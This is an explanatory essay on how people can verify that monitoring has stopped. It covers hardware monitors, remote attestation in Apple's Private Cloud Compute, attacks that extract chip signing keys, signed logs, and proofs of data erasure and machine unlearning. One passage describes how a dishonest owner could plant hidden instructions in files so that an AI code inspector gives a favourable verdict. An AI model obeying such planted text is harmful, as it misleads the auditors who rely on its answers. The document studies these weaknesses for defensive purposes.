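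An independent instrument can sometimes check whether a microphone is on. In *TickTock*, Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022) built a device that is held against a laptop and picks up the faint electromagnetic signal that the microphone's circuits emit when they are on. It correctly recognised the microphone's status on 27 of 30 laptops. The three failures were all Apple machines, and on those, detecting no signal would not have shown that the microphone was off.

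People can check that a camera is covered without using an instrument, but a cover blocks only light. According to Apple's security documentation, closing the lid of a recent MacBook disconnects the microphone in hardware but not the camera, because the closed lid already blocks the camera's view. Covering a street camera's lens likewise does little to stop it from picking up sound. TechRadar reports that Flock's cameras were capable of processing sound to detect screams, gunshots and crashes, a feature the company dropped after criticism.

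Cutting the power ranks above covering a camera because it stops both sound and pictures. However, a camera with a solar panel or battery may keep running after someone disconnects the mains, and Henrico County's crews collected solar panels along with their cameras. For a passer-by, a cover may be the better evidence. She can see a bag, but she can't easily tell an unplugged camera on a tall pole from a working one, so she has to take the police chief's word that it is unplugged. A city that can do both gives her more assurance than either measure alone.

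### A monitor for a phone

These measures suit a device that people can do without. A journalist who needs her phone cannot leave it in a bag, and in a war zone its radio signals may reveal where she is. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, and Edward Snowden, who disclosed the NSA's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, proposed a remedy for journalists in *Against the Law* (2016). They cited the case of Marie Colvin, a reporter whose family alleged that Syrian forces had traced her communications before they killed her in 2012.

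A phone's aeroplane mode is a software switch, so hostile software could show the aeroplane symbol while the radios kept transmitting. Huang and Snowden therefore designed a separate module, initially for the iPhone 6, with wires to the circuits that carry signals to and from the phone's radios. It has its own processor and display and does not rely on anything the phone reports. If a radio becomes active when the owner believes it is off, the module raises an alarm. Huang and Snowden wanted users to be able to inspect the design and test the module in the field.

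Their proposal gives a non-expert owner close to physical evidence of whether an intact device is transmitting, though she has to trust whoever built and installed the module. The module doesn't detect recording. A phone could record a conversation in aeroplane mode, store it, and send it the next day when she turned the radios on to make a call. She would expect the module to show traffic then, so the upload wouldn't stand out. To rule this out, she would also need to disconnect the microphone.

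### Where physical measures run out

Some sensors are hard to disconnect because they are built into something people need. San Diego fitted more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and other sensors, at first to study traffic and parking, and its police later used the video in investigations. In September 2020, the mayor ordered the cameras off until the city had rules for them. According to local press reports, the sensors and the lamps shared a power supply, so the city could not cut power to the cameras without also turning off the lights. The police lost access to the video, but residents still had to rely on a statement about who could see it. A city can avoid this problem by requiring a separate switch for the sensors before it buys the lamps.

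Nobody can cover a sensor they do not know about, and even an official list may include devices with no fixed location. One of Evanston's 19 cameras was a mobile unit that could be attached to a squad car, so a resident who found no cameras on the 18 poles would still have had to account for the mobile one.

A city has no control over devices that others own, such as the Flock cameras that businesses run in Madison Heights. Flock also sells to homeowners' associations, and some of these customers share their data with the police. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Rogelberg that police could run immigration-related searches on cameras owned by school districts.

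Putting a bag over a camera also doesn't delete the pictures it has already taken. Flock says it deletes its customers' data after 30 days by default, but residents can't check this on its servers.

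## Proving which software handles the data

Even if a resident of Evanston could go into Flock's data centre, she couldn't tell by looking whether a server was keeping pictures or deleting them. Remote attestation can give her evidence of which program the server is running. A chip inside the server signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded, and a phone checks the statement before sending any data. Apple introduced such a system in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It gives users much better evidence than a privacy policy does, though only about the machines that take part.

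### One request, from phone to server

Suppose a woman asks her phone to summarise a letter from her doctor, and the phone passes the job to a larger AI model in a data centre. Encryption protects the letter on the way. But the server has to decrypt the letter to summarise it, and from then on her privacy depends on the server's software. With remote attestation, the exchange works roughly as follows:

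1. The operator enters the hash of each approved version of its software in a transparency log.
2. When the server starts, a protected part of its hardware hashes the software. The result is the measurement, m = H(software).
3. The server creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing m and the public key, with a signing key that derives from secrets set in the chip during manufacture.
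4. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and looks for m in the log.
5. If m is there, the phone encrypts the letter with the public key in the report. If not, it sends nothing.

The report ties the measurement to the public key, so only the server that the chip measured can decrypt the letter, as long as the private key never leaves it. An operator therefore cannot show the phone a clean report from one server and have a different server read the letter.

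In most data centres, the operator's staff can use a managing program called a hypervisor to read everything that the software under it is doing. A trusted execution environment prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that processors from the chip maker AMD encrypt the protected software's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. The hypervisor can still shut the software down, but it cannot read or secretly alter it. Users must instead trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, as well as whoever has physical custody of the machine.

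They also have to trust the program itself. Asad and colleagues warn that a chip will correctly report the measurement of a program with a backdoor, because the measurement identifies the program but doesn't show how it behaves. Someone therefore has to examine the program behind each hash in the log.

Software that a server loads after it starts is harder to verify. AMD's report describes only the state at launch. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, also has registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new file changes the register's value from r to H(r, H(file)), where H is a hash function, as in an append-only log. A verifier can therefore tell if somebody loaded a file and left it off the list of loaded files.

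### Adding one logging component

Suppose an engineer adds a small component that saves a copy of every letter. This changes the software's hash completely. If the operator leaves the new hash out of the log, phones find no match and stop sending letters. Presenting the old hash would require a forged report, because the chip signs the hash it measured. If the operator moves the component to another machine, it receives only encrypted text. If the operator enters the new hash in the log, phones accept the altered server and the component works.

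An operator can still log and run a version that monitors people, so attestation does not rule out monitoring. It does make secret monitoring harder, because the entry stays in the log and anyone who obtains the program can compare it with the previous version. This protection depends on whether outsiders get the program and how soon. Apple promises to publish each version of its server software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner in some cases. A monitoring program could therefore run for almost three months before a researcher could find it, and by then it would have copied the data.

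### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for the servers that handle its users' AI requests:

| Requirement | What Apple promises | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | Deletion after each answer, and new disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy does not depend on outside equipment behaving well | The machines that route requests never hold the keys to decrypt them |
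| No privileged runtime access | Apple's own staff cannot get round the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system | Routing that does not reveal who sent a request |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software that is really in use | A public log, published programs, and phones that refuse anything else |

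The first and third requirements would make it harder for the engineer to keep the letters. Letters saved on the server's disk would become unreadable at the next restart, and only records of a fixed, pre-approved kind could leave the server. She would have to change those protections too, which would give researchers more alterations to notice.

Users of Google's private analytics system cannot verify that it deletes their uploads on time. Apple's stateless design also avoids this problem, because its servers are supposed to keep no user data after they respond.

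The fourth requirement, non-targetability, matters most to someone who fears that an operator is watching her in particular. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer has to choose a small group of servers without information identifying the user, and the phone then encrypts the request for those servers.

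In an invented example, an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers, and ten servers chosen at random can read each request. The attacker can therefore decrypt about 1 per cent of requests. If a user makes 100 requests, there is a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the attacker can decrypt at least one. The attacker could not tell from the routing that the request was hers, but if it contained a doctor's letter, the letter might well include her name. The design therefore protects people better against deliberate surveillance than against an occasional leak.

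Apple opened the system to outside researchers on 24 October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log for consistency and download, run and modify the server programs. Apple also released the source code of some important components, including the filter on what the servers may log and the code the phone uses to enforce the check. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on the servers, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

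A researcher with these tools can test most of the claim about software, but she runs the programs in a virtual machine with a modified start-up process and operating system core. She cannot use the virtual machine to test the chips in Apple's data centres. For those, Apple relies on its own procedures. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, then checks it again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process.

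### The move to Google's data centres

In 2026, Apple extended the system to computers that it does not make or house. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding requests now go to Google Cloud, where they run on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX, alongside Google's Titan security chip. The five requirements remain the same. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions Apple has approved.

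For the new setting, Apple added an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data if an attacker took them over, Apple also requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware and keys on which the rest of the checks depend. Because at least two are required, a phone should not accept a server based on Intel's signature alone.

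*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Apple repeated its old promise even though its own security chip, the Secure Enclave, plays no part in the new servers. Apple's hardware list confirms this. The post also cites Apple's admission that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. This is a fair criticism of the launch, because the published requirements described a system that was not yet fully in place.

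The blog's main objection concerns reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program file as the operator. Without reproducible builds, according to the blog, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the servers run software built from the published code.

Apple promises to publish every program file (the binary, in machine code) but only part of the source code. A researcher can hash the binary and compare the result with the log, and the phone compares the log with the server's report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) confirms that a verifier can work out the expected measurement independently if either the binary is public or the source is open and the build reproducible. Outsiders can therefore establish which binary is running without relying on Apple's word. Without the full source, their inspection is less convenient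 and perhaps less thorough, since machine code is harder to read and a hidden logger would be easier to miss.

The blog compares Apple's new system with WhatsApp's, which the security firm Trail of Bits audited in 2025. According to the blog, the auditors rated eight findings as high severity, and each was a way to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. They also reported that WhatsApp's system lacked a reproducible build. The audit illustrates why a signed report is reliable only for what the chip measured. If an operator can change a file that the measurement leaves out, it can add a logger without changing m. The audit does not show that Apple made the same mistakes.

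### Auditing code that stays secret

Few operators are likely to publish their programs as Apple does. A camera company may regard its software as a trade secret and could offer a city only its hash and an assurance about what it does. The city could confirm that the servers run a program with that hash, but it would have to take the company's word for what the program does.

Imamura proposes to close this gap with two public tools, each running in a trusted execution environment that attests to which tool it is. The first compiles the secret source code, and the second audits it. They issue certificates that contain hashes instead of the code:

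- build certificate: source with hash h produces a program with measurement m
- audit certificate: source with hash h received verdict v
- report from the working server: this machine is running m

Both certificates contain the same h, and the first certificate and the server's report contain the same m. The verifier can therefore conclude that the running program came from source code that received verdict v, without seeing the program or its source code. The audit could check, for instance, that the program keeps no data between requests, or that confidential inputs never reach an untrusted output. A city would want to know similar things about its camera contractor.

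Imamura's much more modest prototype checks a short program's syntax, runs a standard security scanner on it and issues the audit certificate. He points out that a developer could commission many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. The city would therefore have to specify the audit in advance instead of accepting whichever certificate the contractor offered.

Two other projects apply the idea to AI models. One is *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), in which a model's owner and an auditor each load their confidential material into a protected machine. The machine runs the auditor's tests and publishes the signed result, and users can later check that their answers come from the tested model. The prototype used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without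 the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor, which was also about 100 times as fast.

Most of that overhead came from running without graphics processors, which newer hardware can include in the protected area. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 to attest to properties of large models. An attestation report might certify which model produced the answers in a chat session, or which dataset went into a training run. The method added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. The aim was low overhead relative to confidential computing on the same equipment, so this figure should not be read as the full overhead of moving a service onto protected machines.

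A user could not learn from a certificate of a model's test scores whether the server saves her messages, because that depends on the software around the model. An auditor needs to read that software's code to find out, and many useful questions about code are hard to answer with a standard scan.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI inspector to check the software. The inspector runs in a trusted execution environment and can read the owner's files, while the verifier outside asks it questions. The inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits, which is too little to leak a 256-bit encryption key or a whole program. A city could ask whether any part of the contractor's code writes images to a disk, without learning how the cameras recognise faces.

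Rowstron tested the inspector on the published code for 21 computer science papers. When he gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. It was less consistent on three questions that did not depend on the paper: whether the code was complete, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron found that most of these were borderline cases, which is somewhat reassuring, but a question about surveillance could be borderline too.

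The experiment also lacked the main protection, a trusted execution environment. Rowstron's processor did not support one, so he emulated it. The AI model ran remotely at Google, which could in principle have seen whatever the inspector read. A dishonest owner could also hide instructions in the files, telling the inspector to give a favourable answer. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, but his system makes the owner sign a record of every file the inspector read, so the trick would leave evidence. That could deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a state that controls the courts.

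### Chips that sign false reports

All these methods depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that they could extract such keys, or the secrets behind them, from Intel and AMD products.

The TEE.fail attack became public in October 2025, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues later presented it at a security conference (*TEE.fail*, 2026). It requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, and the equipment costs less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that in some cases they obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines "in trusted status". The keys also let them undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which relies on the processor beside them.

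Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD EPYC Milan processors. AMD's signing keys are derived from this secret. The attack used only software and required no physical access, but it assumed complete control of the host computer, including the ability to replace its firmware. An attacker with the seed can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so a report that the machine has all the latest security fixes offers no protection.

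| Attack | Products | Access needed | Reported cost | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia's GPU protection | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel: outside the scope of its protections. AMD: no mitigation planned |
| Battering RAM and Wiretap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Physical | Battering RAM: "low-cost" | Intel: outside the scope |
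| Root seed extraction | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Full software control of the host | No figure given | AMD: no action necessary |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three newer generations of Xeon among the platforms that the TEE.fail researchers attacked. Shen and Qin describe Battering RAM as low-cost and note that it gets past checks that a server makes only at start-up.

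With a stolen key, an operator could sign a report stating that a server runs Apple's published software, or anyone else's, when it runs a version with the logger. A phone that relied on this report alone would find a valid signature and a listed hash, so it would encrypt the doctor's letter with a key the operator controls, and the user would notice nothing. Someone with stolen keys could also produce certificates for audits that never took place.

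In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD explains that it refused to act on TEE.fail because physical attacks were never within the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position. Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply about the root seed attack, in which the company argued that the attack depends on another one, which exploits a flaw it had already disclosed. That does not change what an attacker can do with a Milan processor once the seed is exposed.

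Intel and AMD's exclusion of physical attacks makes sense for a business that rents computers from a large cloud provider. The business mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and it can assume that the provider will not attach unauthorised equipment to its own servers. But the operator whose claim a watched person wants to check often owns the building, employs the technicians and has unlimited time with the machines. A city's camera contractor that ran its own servers, for example, could attempt physical attacks on them.

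Apple's arrangement with Google is better protected than a system that depends on Intel alone. A forged Intel report should fail without the second root of trust, and so should a server outside the hardware ledger. The second root of trust would offer weaker protection if it came from Google's Titan chip and Google were the attacker, because Google also has physical custody of the Intel machines. Two vendors' signatures are independent evidence only if no single party can interfere with both. Nothing in the public record suggests that Google has tried such an attack.

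### Proving where a machine is

Since physical access is the main weakness, it would help to know who has it. An ordinary attestation report identifies the software and confirms that the chip is genuine, but does not show whether the computer is in a guarded data centre or the operator's basement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this information. Many servers contain a second security chip, a Trusted Platform Module, which can carry a certificate from the cloud provider. The proposed protocol links a report from that module to the processor's report, so a verifier can check that both come from the same physical machine.

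The system runs on Intel TDX machines in Google Cloud. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, because the protocol needs measurements taken after launch and AMD's reports cover only the state at launch. If somebody breaks the link between the two reports, users still have the processor's ordinary protection.

The proposal assumes that the cloud provider is honest about its machines. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a provider that attacked its customers' servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. Imamura likewise recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that issue audit certificates. Relying on an outside host is sensible for a bank or a camera company that rents its computers, but it does not help when the operator is itself the cloud provider. It would also fail for Bostrom's general overseer, because a state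 that had put a tag on everyone in the world could compel the owner of any data centre.

### Other machines and missing entries

Even a genuine report from an uncompromised chip covers only one machine. Suppose the camera contractor runs a server with published software that analyses each picture and then deletes it. Residents check the server's report, and everything in it is true. But the cameras also send every picture to a second server, which issues no reports. The first server has no information about the second, so examining the first won't reveal the copying.

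Apple's design avoids much of this problem because the sender does the checking. The phone encrypts the letter so that only approved servers can read it. The user still has to trust that the phone, whose software Apple also makes, doesn't send a second copy encrypted differently. Researchers can examine that software on devices they own, but residents can't do the same with a street camera. A contractor could build cameras that attest to their own software and encrypt pictures only for approved servers. Residents would then have evidence about those cameras, but not about any undeclared ones.

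In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe the same difficulty inside companies that use many AI agents. Their product identifies each agent, checks what it may do and records its actions in a signed log. All three functions depend on the agent presenting itself to the system. An agent that never does so leaves no failed check or suspicious record, so they treat finding undeclared agents as a separate task.

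Signed logs have a related weakness, which is that entries can be missing even when all the others are valid. If a contractor gives an auditor the entries from March to May, she can verify each signature and each link in the chain, but she cannot tell what happened in June. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want each exported log to include the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software cannot determine whether the log is complete, it should mark it as incomplete. They admit that their own system once got this wrong.

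An operator that holds both the database and the signing keys can rewrite the whole history with new hashes and signatures. The new version would pass every internal check, and only an outsider's earlier copy or hash would expose it. An operator might also show different logs to different people. For example, the log sent to one user's phone could include the hash of the logging software, while the log that researchers study omits it. People can detect this by comparing the latest hashes of their logs over a channel the operator does not control.

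## Proving that records and learned traces are gone

A camera contractor can attest to the software on every server it declares and still hold a year of recordings from before that software was installed. Its staff could later search them for someone who was of no interest when she was filmed, and a better AI model might find things the original software missed. Apple's attested servers avoid this problem by keeping nothing after each answer. Most overseers have an archive, though, and some operators have also trained a model on it. An operator that keeps the archive and the model has not fully stopped monitoring, because it can still learn new things about people from old data.

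### A copy leaves no mark

Copying a digital file leaves the original unchanged, so an auditor who watches a contractor wipe a disk cannot tell whether somebody copied it earlier. A log might show the copying, but the contractor usually controls the log. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, conclude that proving deletion to a user is "impossible in general" because a malicious company could always have made secret copies. They allow for exceptions, such as when a company has limited storage or the data is held in quantum form. An operator can also prove narrower claims about a single device, an encryption key or the design of a system.

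### Filling a device's memory

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the earliest software method for proving that a device has erased its memory, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). The verifier makes the device overwrite its old data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a simple version in which the verifier sends as much random data as the device has writable memory, then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for older data.

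Suppose a small camera has one megabyte of writable memory and its operator wants to keep a 100-kilobyte picture. The camera can then store only 900 kilobytes of the random data and has to guess the other 800,000 bits, with a 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of success. In Perito and Tsudik's version, the device sends back a short hash of the random data instead of all of it. It computes the hash with a secret key, and can't start until it has the key.

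The camera could still cheat if another computer stored the random data and supplied the answers. Every software-based protocol up to 2019 therefore assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier during the test. That year, Rolando Trujillo-Rasua proposed timing the answers instead. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a microsecond of the question must come from within 150 metres.

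Cloud companies have a related tool, the proof of space, which shows that a server has set aside a certain amount of storage. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), it is a poor substitute for a proof of erasure because existing versions need memory proportional to m log m to prove that m is in use. A large part of the device could therefore still hold old data.

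Proofs of erasure suit a camera that a city is about to return to its supplier, but they cover only the memory that the verifier fills. Copies of any pictures the camera uploaded before the test would survive. To prove that a data centre has been erased this way, a verifier would need a complete list of its disks and would have to fill every one while the building was cut off from the outside.

### Destroying the key

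Destroying the key to an encrypted archive makes the whole archive unreadable, along with any forgotten backups encrypted with the same key. The verifier then needs evidence that a single 256-bit key is gone, rather than the contents of a warehouse of disks. But the key, like other data, can be copied without leaving a trace. A security chip can generate a key that it never releases and later sign a statement that it has erased the key. The verifier then relies on the chip, as she does with remote attestation.

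If the archive's key is split among several parties, residents need only one of them to be honest. Suppose the city, a court and a civil liberties group each hold a random string, and the key is K = k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃, where ⊕ combines the strings bit by bit. Nobody can learn anything about K from any two of the strings. If one holder destroys its string, nobody can read the archive, even if the other two have kept copies of theirs.

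This works only if the holders never bring the strings together. Whenever the contractor needs to search the recordings, somebody must assemble the key, and anyone present could copy it or the decrypted pictures. Key splitting therefore suits an archive kept for emergencies better than one that an overseer analyses every day.

### Deletion that leaves no trace

An honest operator can also fail to delete data by mistake, and Garg and colleagues wrote their definition for operators of this kind. Their standard is that a deletion should "leave no trace". They compare a real run of the system, in which a person supplies data and later has it deleted, with an ideal run in which she never supplied anything. The design meets the standard if, for every procedure D that tries to tell the runs apart:

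|P(D(state, view) = 1 in the real run) − P(D(state, view) = 1 in the ideal run)| ≤ ε

Here "state" is what the operator's memory contains at the end, "view" is what everyone else has seen, and ε is negligibly small. Noninterference also compares two histories, but it covers only what an outsider can see. This definition includes the operator's memory, so an auditor needs the system's design to apply it.

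The standard covers some traces that are easy to miss. If a server stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file may reveal its size and owner. The operator must also delete any data it computed from the file. It must not have passed the file to anyone else, because it could not be sure of getting it back. Garg and colleagues also give a weaker version of the standard for operators that share data and forward deletion requests. If a published statistic has differential privacy, the operator can leave it unchanged, because one person's data hardly affected it.

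A strict definition of deletion, which allows no trace of the data to remain, makes audits harder because a log entry showing that someone requested deletion on 3 March is itself a trace. In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) argue that deletion and privacy are separate goals, and they offer a definition that doesn't require an operator to hide that the data existed. Their definition seems more practical for verifying that monitoring has stopped, since an auditor needs some record of what the operator deleted.

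### What Amazon kept from Alexa recordings

*United States v. Amazon.com*, which the US Justice Department filed for the Federal Trade Commission on 31 May 2023, involved data computed from recordings. The complaint alleged that when users deleted recordings of what they had said to the voice assistant Alexa, Amazon deleted the audio but for a time kept written transcripts. It also alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that even then it did not remove the transcripts from all its databases. A parent who saw a recording disappear from the app would have had no sign that a transcript remained on a server.

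The Commission said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement barred it from creating or improving any "data product" with voice data users had asked it to delete. The announced terms did not require it to destroy speech models it had already trained, so those models could keep whatever they had learned from the recordings.

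### Certified deletion with quantum states

Deletion can be proven if the holder was unable to copy the record. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare this to lending someone a locked safe. A borrower who returns the safe unopened, and never had the key while holding it, has no way to read the contents later. An ordinary encrypted file can't provide this assurance, because the borrower can copy it before returning it and wait for the key to leak. Quantum states can provide it, because the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying an unknown quantum state.

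Suppose a woman wants a company to store an encrypted message and later prove that it has deleted it:

1. She prepares a row of particles, each holding a random bit in one of two ways, A or B, and keeps the pattern secret. Measuring a particle the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit.
2. She encrypts the message with the A bits and keeps a list of the B bits as a check.
3. To delete the message, the company measures every particle the B way, which destroys the A bits, and sends her the results.
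4. She compares the results with her list.

If the company had measured the particles in the way that preserves the message, it would get each check bit right only half the time. With 100 check bits, its chance of passing would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Real equipment makes errors, so a practical version has to tolerate a few wrong answers. Broadbent and Islam believe that current quantum technology is good enough for their scheme.

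*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that after a successful deletion, an encrypted message stays hidden even if someone later reveals the key. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends certified deletion to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a given recipient, and suggests that it could help people enforce the right to be forgotten against cloud companies.

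Street cameras record ordinary bits, which anyone can copy, so converting last year's footage into quantum states would not remove existing copies. Using quantum storage from the start would not solve the problem either, because an overseer has to read data to monitor people. Once it has decrypted a picture and identified a face, the result is ordinary information, which can also be copied. Certified deletion protects people from a company that stores their data but can never read it, and so could not have used it to monitor them.

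### What a trained model retains

Deleting a picture from a server does not change a model that an operator has already trained on it. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, define machine unlearning as removing the influence of particular training data from a model while preserving its performance as far as possible. In exact unlearning, the result has to be statistically indistinguishable from a model trained without those data:

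w′ ~ A(D \ D_f)

Here w′ is the new model, A is the training procedure, D is the original dataset and D_f is the part to remove. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch without D_f, but this takes a lot of computation. An operator can reduce the computation by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a small model on each. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the small model whose part contained it. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model, and the result is only close to what retraining would produce.

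Verifiers can check unlearning by examining a model's answers or its parameters, the numbers set during training. The results may conflict. Xue and colleagues cite research in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another, so an operator could publish only the favourable result.

### Membership inference

The best-known behavioural check is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to give more confident answers about examples they were trained on, so the tester compares the model's confidence on the record with that of models trained without the record.

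The proper way to check whether a model retains traces of a record is to compare it with the same model trained in the same way on everything except that record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, point out that people who ask for their data to be removed do not have this second model. They usually have to rely on substitutes trained on similar data. If a face recognition model is unusually confident about a woman's photograph, the operator may have trained it on that photograph, or on one a friend took a second later. Low confidence does not show that the photograph was left out, because one photograph among millions may have had little effect on the model.

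Even a full inspection of a model may not show whether it was trained on a given record, because its parameters can be identical either way, according to research cited in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022). Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) write in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* that membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, gives unstable results, and that a check that works immediately after unlearning may fail once the operator trains the model further.

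Someone who plans ahead can get stronger evidence that a model was trained on her data. Suppose she writes 1,000 random sentences and posts only one of them, chosen at random. If a language model later assigns that sentence a higher probability than each of the other 999, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. Like other honeytokens, the sentence can show that her data was used but cannot rule it out.

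### Faked answers

An operator that knows which records a verifier will ask about can change the model's answers about them without removing what it learned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tried this with image classifiers, including one that recognised faces. To fake the removal of a whole category, such as one person, they altered only the model's final layer so that it gave confused answers about that person. To fake the removal of individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that detected those pictures and returned answers typical of pictures the model had never been trained on.

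The fakes passed three tests based on the model's answers 97.0 per cent of the time for categories and 97.7 per cent for individual pictures. Zhou and colleagues also ran two tests of the model's internal workings. The table gives their results for individual pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The last column applies Bayes' rule for a verifier who starts at 50 per cent and assumes that a dishonest operator would use this fake.

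| Evidence the test uses | Honest retraining passes | Faked unlearning passes | Confidence in the operator after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the deleted pictures | 93.1% | 99.1% | 48% |
| Membership inference | 92.4% | 96.9% | 49% |
| Changes in the model's answers | 95.2% | 97.8% | 49% |
| Gradients, which show how the parameters respond to the pictures | 91.8% | 21.6% | 81% |
| Internal activity while the model processes the pictures | 96.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

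When an operator passes any of the first three tests, the verifier becomes slightly less confident that the records and learned traces are gone, because an operator who fakes the deletion passes more often than an honest one.

Zhou and colleagues designed the last test themselves. It runs the old and new models on the deleted pictures and on similar pictures the operator was allowed to keep, then compares how much the models' internal activity has changed for each set. The new model passes if at least two of four measures have shifted more for the deleted pictures than chance would explain. Across all the datasets and unlearning methods, the test was right 98.9 per cent of the time for categories and 94.9 per cent for individual pictures.

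The test is much less reliable when the operator removes only some of the requested pictures. In one experiment, the model passed 65 per cent of the time after the operator had removed three quarters of them. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the verifier's equipment reports the submitted model's activity accurately, and they do not check whether the operator uses the same model in its service. Their results cover image classifiers, not chat models.

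The verifier also needs a copy of every picture whose removal she is checking. That is easy if the pictures are a user's own uploads, but residents never had the footage from a street camera. The operator would have to give it to an auditor before deleting it, and residents would then have to trust the auditor to delete it too.

### A retraining record that checks out

A verifier can examine the retraining instead of the finished model. The operator gives her a record of every step, including the batch of data it used and the resulting parameters. She repeats the steps and checks that the results match and that no batch contains a deleted record.

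Zhang and colleagues found a way for an operator to pass this check without retraining honestly. Whenever a batch would have contained a deleted picture, the operator uses the most similar remaining picture from the same category instead. Every step in the record is genuine, so the verifier finds no error. But the operator has used the deleted pictures to steer the new model towards what it would have learned from them.

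The method also passed a test in which data owners plant pictures before training, each with a small pixel pattern and a false label. If the model still associates the pattern with the false label after the supposed unlearning, the operator has not removed the planted pictures. On three image datasets, the test had an estimated 0.997 to 0.999 probability of accepting the substituted model, almost the same as for honest retraining.

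The title's claim that verification is "fragile" needs qualifying somewhat, because the substitution brought very little benefit. On CIFAR-10, the original model scored 100 out of 100 on the pictures due for deletion. The score fell to 83.6 after honest retraining and to 82.4 after retraining with the most similar pictures. When deletions were uneven across categories, the method improved overall performance by about one to three points, but results varied widely between runs.

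Zhang and colleagues preserved more of what the model had learned by editing the records of the original training. This method kept the score at 100, but the planted pictures exposed it almost every time, and it could pass the step-by-step check only if the verifier tolerated small numerical errors. The experiments therefore show that a valid record does not prove good faith, but not that an operator can preserve much of what a model learned and still pass both checks.

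### Cryptographic proof of unlearning

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a scheme in which the operator proves that it carried out the unlearning, without revealing its data or model:

1. The operator publishes hashes that commit it to a particular model and training dataset.
2. When a user asks for a record to be removed, the operator updates the model by a method agreed in advance and publishes new hashes.
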